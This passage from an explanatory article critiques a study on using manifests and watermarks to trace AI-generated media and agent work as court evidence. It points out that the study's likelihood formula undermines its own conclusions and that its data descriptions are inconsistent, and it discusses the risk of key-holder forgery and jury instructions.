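L = 1 − (1 − 0.6m)(1 − 0.3w)(1 − 0.1z)
likelihood ratio = L / (1 − L)
```

The researchers propose admitting a file only if its likelihood ratio is at least 10, meaning that the evidence is at least ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This is a modest standard for tracing. If all the agents are equally likely to be responsible before the evidence is considered, a ratio of 10 makes agent B 83% likely to be responsible when there are three agents, but only 9% likely when there are a hundred.

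They tested a manifest and three watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video, and report how often each method detected its mark at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000:

| Condition of the file | Manifest | Best single watermark | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Cropped, compressed or re-encoded | 0% | 86.2% | 92.1% |
| Regenerated by another model | 0% | 67.1% | 78.4% |
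| Attacked to remove the watermark | 0% | 24.3% | 41.3% |

The paper concludes that the combined system supports admission in the first three conditions and is "contestable" in the last. But under its own formula, *L* is 0.748 and the ratio is about 3 even if all three scores are perfect, so the rule would reject every file.

The more usual calculation, dividing the detection rate by the false-alarm rate, gives ratios of 784 for regenerated files and 413 for attacked ones. Both are far above 10, so this method doesn't explain why the attacked files are only contestable.

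There are other reasons for caution. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva say they set aside 2,400 files for the final test, but their main results claim 2,000 for each of the three media, or 6,000 in total. They describe the data both as public and as available on request. They also say they used public releases of Sora and Veo 2, although OpenAI and Google are not known to have released either model for others to run. Their general finding that watermarks outlast manifests is believable, because other studies also find this, but the exact figures need an independent check before a court relies on them.

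The tests are even weaker support for tracing agents, because they include no text, code or work by several agents and don't cover forgery with a stolen signing key. The formula also treats the three kinds of evidence as independent. If the company signs the manifests, holds the watermark keys and runs the model, one dishonest administrator could fake all three. In a dispute with a customer, three matching marks might then be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

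The researchers' model jury instruction is more useful than their formula. It lets jurors weigh a manifest, a watermark result and other signs of authenticity against evidence of alteration. The party offering the recording still has to prove its case. For an agent's work, a judge could also tell jurors to consider who controlled the keys and logs. It would also help if the company had saved its detection results at the time. Under the Code of Practice, users can request a signed copy that includes a hash of the file, the detector's identity and the time of the test.
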